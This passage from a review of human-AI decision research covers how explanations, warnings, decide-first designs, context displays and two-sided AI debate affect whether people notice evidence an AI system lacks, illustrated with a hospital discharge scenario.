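Their own results show that readers can't easily tell from the text whether it describes the AI's actual reasoning. People rated the argument written afterwards as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer 83 percent of the time, compared with 56.5 percent for the full reasoning. But a different model had written that argument after the first model answered, so it was not a record of the first model's reasoning.

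In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether people notice when a step is missing from an AI model's reasoning. They took 400 moral situations, each with a picture and a short text, and had a model write a careful line of reasoning about each one. They left some intact and edited others to remove an important step or add a contradiction or an invented detail. Each of 800 participants read one line of reasoning and said whether it contained a factual or logical error.

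Participants reported an error in 39.4 percent of the texts with a missing step, compared with 69.0 percent of those with a contradiction and 66.3 percent of those with an invented detail. They also reported errors in 15.5 percent of the intact texts, so some of the apparent detections were probably false alarms. A missing step lowered agreement with the AI's verdict only slightly, from 4.21 to 4.00 on a seven-point scale, while an invented detail lowered it to 3.38.

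The wording of the question may account for part of the difference. Someone could notice that a consideration was missing from the reasoning and still answer that it contained no factual or logical error. By contrast, the physicians who reviewed draft messages caught omissions about as often as factual mistakes.

A confident tone made errors harder to notice. When the AI used phrases such as "without doubt", the odds that people reported an error were about 40 percent lower than with neutral wording. These phrases had no detectable effect on how much people agreed with the AI or said they trusted it, so a hospital that surveyed its doctors about trust would miss an effect like this.

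Park and colleagues found that omissions, the flaw their participants were least likely to notice, were also the most common flaw in the unedited reasoning of six AI models. The experiment directly varied whether content was missing, but every participant saw some reasoning, so it does not show whether people would have judged better without seeing any.

### Why the results differ

These experiments varied different things, and only some of them involved missing evidence.

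| Study | What the researchers hid or showed | Missing evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | The AI's reasoning, rewritten | A decisive score that the AI lacked and participants had | Reasoning increased agreement and reduced the benefit of the score |
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | The model's formula | None on the screen, but the model ignored an odd layout | The formula reduced corrections of large mistakes in three of four experiments, but not when a warning pointed out the layout |
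| Matschak and colleagues | The influence of each feature | None withheld on purpose | No clear overall effect on harmful switches |
| Palod and colleagues | Full reasoning, a summary or an argument | None withheld on purpose | Full reasoning increased acceptance of right answers only |
| Park and colleagues | A step within the reasoning | The step itself | Readers often missed the omission |

None of these experiments tests WYSIATI by name, and together they do not support the simple expectation that hiding a system's process makes it worse. In the hiring and apartment experiments, people who saw less of the process made better use of facts that the system had ignored. The results with exam questions suggest that hiding the process does make WYSIATI worse.

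Whether showing the reasoning helps depends partly on whether it can reveal that the system lacked some information. In the hiring experiment, participants already knew that the AI lacked the fit score, so the reasoning could still persuade them but could not provide this benefit, the main one that one might hope for. A doctor who does not know what information a discharge system uses might learn from its reasons that it considered only laboratory results. That could help her, as feature transparency helped people predict demand.

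A fairer test would therefore leave some participants unaware of what the AI lacks, and show the AI's reasoning to half of them and half of those who know. If the reasoning improved decisions only among the unaware participants, it would be revealing what the AI lacks. If it increased agreement with the AI equally in both groups, it would probably just be persuasive.

The task matters too, because people can check some kinds of reasons more easily than others. A reader may be able to follow the steps in a physics solution and find an error. A claim that a job candidate resembles people the company has rejected is harder to test, and one can nearly always find a past case to support it.

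Expertise helps people check reasons, but the evidence that it protects them from automation bias is mixed. Romeo and Conti conclude that professional experience is the most important protection, and they describe an experiment in which teaching non-experts about the subject made them rely less on wrong predictions. Yet *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, found that written reasoning could erase the experts' advantage. When the AI was wrong and showed only its answer, tutors were wrong 66.0 percent of the time and other people 75.5 percent. With written reasoning, the error rates were 75.0 and 79.7 percent, and the difference was no longer significant. Highlighting passages in the text did not increase overreliance in the same way.

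People who merely feel familiar with a task may respond differently to explanations from people who are good at it. In *I Can Do Better Than Your AI*, Schaffer, O'Donovan and colleagues (2019) had 529 people play a game about splitting restaurant bills, with advice from an automated assistant. Explanations persuaded only people who said they knew very little about such games. Among those who reported more familiarity, explanations led to automation bias, even though players could see all the information the assistant used.

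The exam experiment found a similar contrast. Among people who said they could not solve a question, accuracy was 46.7 percent without an explanation and 58.9 percent with the full reasoning. Among those who said they knew the answer, the figures were 80.0 and 63.6 percent. These groups were small and people sorted themselves into them, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, it is plausible that an explanation helps people who have little else to go on and distracts those who can already judge the answer.

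Finally, explanations affect how much effort it takes to check advice. In a study that Romeo and Conti review, Cecil and colleagues found that complicated explanations can take so much effort that people stop examining the advice. Simplifying explanations does not solve the problem, because another study in the same review found that explanations with very little information made people especially vulnerable to wrong advice.

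An explanation can also make some checks much quicker than others. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues in which radiologists saw heatmaps of the image areas an AI's suggestions were based on. The heatmaps improved accuracy when the AI was right but tended to lead to overdiagnosis when it was wrong, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest of the image. Similarly, a doctor who reads in an explanation that a patient's white cell count is normal can confirm it in seconds, but finding out who will be at home with the patient takes as long as before, and the explanation gives her no reason to ask.

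## Prompts and displays that bring missing evidence to mind

A hospital could change its discharge screen to prompt the doctor to ask who will be at home with the patient. To avoid an unsafe discharge, she has to suspect that information is missing, work out what it is, find it, and weigh it against the automated recommendation.

A warning that the system makes mistakes can make a clinician suspicious of a recommendation to discharge a patient, but it doesn't identify the missing fact. If she is asked to decide before she sees the recommendation, she has a chance to think of that fact herself. She can also learn it from a display of the patient's circumstances, and learn why it matters from an argument against discharge.

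Any of these might also just make her doubt the system. Her distrust is selective if she rejects more wrong advice but still accepts right advice, and blanket if she rejects more of both.

### Why less agreement is not enough

Suppose a doctor and the system initially disagree about whether to discharge each of 100 patients. The system does not take into account whether a patient lives alone. It is right about 50 of the 60 patients who live with someone, but only 10 of the 40 who live alone. The table shows the results of different ways the doctor could respond to the system's advice.

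| The doctor's response | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows all of it | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Rejects 40 recommendations at random | 36 | 24 | 52 |
| Rejects the 40 for patients who live alone | 50 | 10 | 80 |

A doctor who rejects advice at random makes eight more mistakes than one who follows all of it. She also follows much less wrong advice, so a researcher who measured only overreliance would report an improvement. The doctor who thinks about living arrangements agrees with the system just as often as the doctor who rejects advice at random, but gets 28 more decisions right.

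Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, provide a way to separate these problems. They start from the best score possible with the available information, which is 80 here. The system alone would score 60 and the doctor alone 40, so combining them well could add 20 to the better of the two. Then

reliance loss = (80 − best score possible at the doctor's rate of agreement) ÷ 20

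discrimination loss = (best score possible at that rate − her actual score) ÷ 20

The doctor who follows all the advice has a reliance loss of (80 − 60) ÷ 20 = 1 and no discrimination loss. The doctor who rejects advice at random has no reliance loss because she follows the right amount of it, but she often follows the wrong advice, so her discrimination loss is (80 − 52) ÷ 20 = 1.4.

A good test of a prompt should report how people respond to correct advice separately from how they respond to wrong advice. To show that the prompt brought missing evidence to mind, the test should also compare cases where that evidence matters with cases where it does not.

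### Warning people about errors

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) describes three experiments on short warnings. Participants diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether dark or light cells were more common in an image. An AI suggested an answer for each of 60 images. The hardest images had a 60 to 40 mix of colours. Among these, the AI was always wrong on the 10 images where one particular colour was more common, and always right on those where the other was.

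In the first experiment, 175 students were told that 20 percent of the AI's suggestions were wrong, that 80 percent were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. The second experiment, with 198 people, tested a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. The third repeated the test with 243 people and added a group that worked without the AI. The table shows how often people misclassified the hardest images.

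| Experiment and message | Errors where the AI was wrong | Errors where the AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| 1, no message | 29% | 5% |
| 1, "80% correct" | 20% | 6% |
| 1, "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2, no warning | about 30% | 6% |
| 2, general warning | 17% | 6% |
| 3, no warning | 35% | 3% |
| 3, general warning | 32% | 5% |
| 3, general warning but no AI | 4% | 13% |

In the first two experiments, the warnings seem to have made people distrust the AI selectively. People followed wrong advice less often and made almost no extra errors where the AI was right. In the third experiment, however, the same general warning made no significant difference while the AI was on.

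Vicente and Matute conclude that stating the risk of error works better than stating accuracy. The averages fit this conclusion, but the difference between the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups was not statistically significant.

They also tested whether people kept making the AI's mistakes after it was switched off. In the third experiment, the error rate on the images the AI had got wrong was then 15 percent for people who had seen the warning, 24 percent for those who had used the AI without the warning, and 6 percent for those who had never used the AI. The researchers count this as a success for the warning, because the people who saw it no longer differed significantly from those who had never used the AI. But the people who saw the warning also did not differ significantly from those who had used the AI without it.

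Students in the first experiment who received no message made the most errors, even though they knew that the AI was sometimes wrong. They later estimated that it had been wrong 22 percent of the time, close to the true figure of 17 percent. A lack of general suspicion therefore does not fully explain why people followed wrong advice, because these students often did not recognise the AI's mistakes.

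The experiments are only indirect evidence about WYSIATI, because nothing was missing from the images. Someone who became suspicious only had to look at the cells again. A doctor who sees a similar warning on the discharge screen might recheck the laboratory results, find nothing wrong and still not think about the patient's home.

Warnings can also make people check more without improving their decisions. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), 93 people used an AI dashboard to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. Before starting, they received general information about the system, a warning that it could make errors, or a reminder that they were responsible for the decision. The researchers also varied how far the dashboard condensed the applicants' data, but this did not change the effects of the instructions.

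People who read about errors checked more on some measures. For the first job, they opened an average of 15.2 pages in one of the dashboard's detailed views, while the group given general information opened 8.3. But they did not choose significantly better applicants. They scored 4.39 out of 5 on each job, while the group given general information scored 4.10 and 4.46 respectively. These scores left little room for improvement, so the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit.

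The group that read about errors also rated its own decisions more highly. The higher ratings may partly reflect the extra checking, though they may also reflect false confidence. Two of the four questions were about whether people had considered all the information and whether they had accepted the dashboard's assessments without checking.

The reminder about responsibility made people feel more responsible, but they checked no more than the group given general information. Each group had only about 30 people, so this is weak evidence that responsibility makes no difference. The result is similar to the earlier finding that making pilots more accountable did not significantly improve their performance.

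### Deciding before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing means designing a system so that people have to think about a decision before they accept its advice. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three versions, one of which required people to decide before they saw the recommendation.

Miller (2023) reports in *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* that these designs slightly reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations but did not significantly improve task performance. Participants also liked them least, which Buçinca and colleagues attributed to a dislike of mental effort.

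If people came to distrust all advice, that would explain why they followed wrong advice less often but made no better decisions overall. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies, including this one, as evidence that cognitive forcing can make people accept less advice, whether or not it is accurate. Alternatively, decisions may have improved by too little for the experiment to detect.

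A doctor who decides before seeing the system's recommendation has time to think, but she may still not consider the patient's home situation. If she doesn't, she will choose discharge, and the recommendation will then seem to confirm her choice. In the jury experiments, by contrast, people had to rate the arguments they had not seen, which drew their attention to what was missing.

Thinking before seeing the AI's recommendation also takes time. Mastrianni and colleagues describe an experiment by Swaroop and colleagues in which people under time pressure answered faster, and with similar accuracy, when they saw the recommendation first. A design that helps a doctor planning a discharge may therefore be a poor choice in an emergency.

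### Showing the surrounding facts

In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023) gave some participants more information about the situation without changing the AI's advice. Participants played the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars and decided whether to land a probe. They examined six charts of the planned trajectory, made a first decision, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final decision.

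Some participants also began with information about the positions of satellites, dust storms and the angle of entry. Some of them had to answer questions about this information, such as what the weather was like near the landing site. Participants who weren't given the information saw only the charts.

In the second of two studies, which had 90 participants, the AI was right on 60 percent of the landings and failed in particular weather conditions. Nobody told participants this. When the AI was wrong, participants agreed with it less often as they received more of the extra information, with average agreement falling toward 40 percent. When the AI was right, agreement tended to rise. Only the fall was statistically significant, but the pattern suggests that participants distrusted the AI selectively.

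The extra information helped, but people who had it also reported more effort and mental demand. Their trust in the AI's abilities did not change significantly.

This experiment varied missing evidence directly, but it does not show that people had failed to allow for what was missing. Someone who saw only the charts could not have worked out the weather by thinking more carefully. As with feature transparency, the extra information could have helped even people who already knew that something was missing.

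The researchers also chose the AI's weakness, so they knew which weather information to show on the screen. A hospital could show patients' living arrangements in the same way only if someone had already realised that they mattered and that the system did not take them into account.

Mastrianni and colleagues tested a display with and without recommendations on 35 doctors and other clinicians. Participants heard reports about injured children and decided whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. For each decision, they had the length of the report, 91 seconds on average, plus 30 seconds. In some cases, a screen collected the findings as participants heard them. In others, it also gave recommendations at the end, three-quarters of which were right.

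The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with the findings and recommendations as with no support. With the findings alone they were 1.26 times as high, which was not statistically significant. The difference between the two kinds of support was also not significant, so the study does not show that adding recommendations was better.

The recommendations cannot account for all of the benefit. Some clinicians settled on an answer while the report was still playing, before they had seen any recommendation. Of these answers, 64 percent were right in the cases that would end with recommendations, compared with 55 percent in the cases with findings alone. The comparison leaves out people who later changed their answers, which may explain some of the gap, and some of it may be chance.

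Of the 31 right answers clinicians gave before seeing a wrong recommendation, they changed only 2 to wrong ones. Of the 66 wrong answers they gave before seeing a right recommendation, they corrected 15. The numbers are small, but this looks more like selective use of the advice than blind agreement or blanket distrust. It also shows how often people keep a first answer even when good advice contradicts it.

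The display of findings repeated what clinicians had just heard, so it could remind them of something they had forgotten, but it contained nothing that was missing from the report. Some clinicians also worried that ignoring a recommendation could have legal consequences or make colleagues distrust them, which gave them a reason unrelated to the evidence to follow it.

### Evidence for and against

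Miller argues that systems should often give no recommendation. In his proposal, called evaluative AI, the user chooses a possible answer and the system gives evidence for and against it. The user can then check other answers the same way before deciding.

He illustrates this with a screen for diagnosing skin lesions. The system narrows seven diagnoses to three but does not rank them. If a doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer, the screen lists the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for it, and the asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against it. An ordinary explanation would usually give only reasons for the system's preferred answer.

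Miller bases part of the argument on Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists. Those who fixed on one explanation did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The best decisions came from trainees who quickly formed a view and then looked for evidence against it. This suggests that a system could help by criticising the doctor's first idea instead of trying to stop her from forming one.

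The proposal could address evidence that the system had but did not show. A discharge system would have to list the slightly low sodium level as a reason to keep the patient in. But it could not list facts it had never received, and the doctor might assume that a balanced list was complete.

Miller presents a framework rather than an experiment, and he acknowledges that people may ignore evidence just as they ignore explanations. He expects the approach to take more effort than following a recommendation, and recommends it for important, infrequent decisions that people have time to consider.

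At one of his talks, more than 100 people said they would prefer a friend who discussed the evidence for and against their ideas, and only three preferred one who gave a verdict. This is weak evidence about what people would use at work, especially since participants in the cognitive forcing experiments liked the more demanding designs least.

### One adviser or two

Experiments on AI debate provide better evidence about the effect of hearing both sides. Researchers developed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that have more knowledge than they do. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person chooses between the answers. Researchers usually compare this with consultancy, in which one AI argues for an answer that may be right or wrong.

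In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. Participants could question the AI advisers, which were all versions of GPT-4o and had reference sources to cite. The single adviser argued for the wrong answer about half the time.

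Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent with debate, but fell slightly, from 61.4 to 60.0 percent, with one adviser. The advantage of debate was large for people with mainstream views, but small and not statistically significant for the sceptics. People's confidence also matched their accuracy better after a debate, which fits the earlier findings that one-sided evidence can make people too confident.

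Debate helped mainly by keeping people from giving up right answers. Among people with mainstream views, 8.6 percent of debates led someone to switch from a right answer to a wrong one, compared with 22.9 percent of sessions with one adviser. Debate was not significantly better than a single adviser at getting people to correct a wrong answer.

These results depend on how often the single adviser was wrong. Combining the published figures shows that people finished with the right answer in 84 percent of sessions when the adviser was right, but only 37 percent when it was wrong. If the adviser is right in a share p of cases,

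accuracy with one adviser = (p × 84%) + ((1 − p) × 37%)

This reaches the 70 percent achieved with debate when p is about 0.7. If people responded in the same way to an adviser that was right 90 percent of the time, their accuracy would be about 79 percent. Hearing both sides would then do more harm than good on average, because it would also give people arguments against many right answers. This calculation is rough, since people would probably learn to trust a reliable adviser more. Still, debate's advantage over an adviser that is wrong half of the time may not apply to one that is usually right.

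*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for less familiar scientific subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The human experiments had 507 participants in total, and each person judged one session. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, taking three short turns each.

Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after a debate, a statistically significant improvement, but changed little after a session with one adviser (51.3 to 48.8 percent). The gain from debate probably overstates its advantage, because the debate group started below the 50 percent expected from guessing and so had more room to improve. The debate group finished about 9 points higher.

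Carro and colleagues also asked some people about a related claim that the debate had not covered. Accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 percent. The researchers describe this as a transfer of the benefit, but the change was not statistically significant, so the experiment gives little evidence that people who hear one debate learn to notice missing evidence about other claims.

In a debate, the other side supplies the missing arguments, so people do not have to think of them. The value of debate depends on what the debaters know. In earlier work that Carro and colleagues review, debate did better than one adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. Without that advantage, debate did not consistently do better than judges answering alone.

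The debate experiments varied whether people heard one side or both, so they are directly relevant to missing arguments. But they did not test whether people who heard one side had forgotten the other side or could not work out what it would say.

If neither debater had the nurse's note saying that the patient lives alone, a doctor could listen to both and feel that she had heard everything without learning this.
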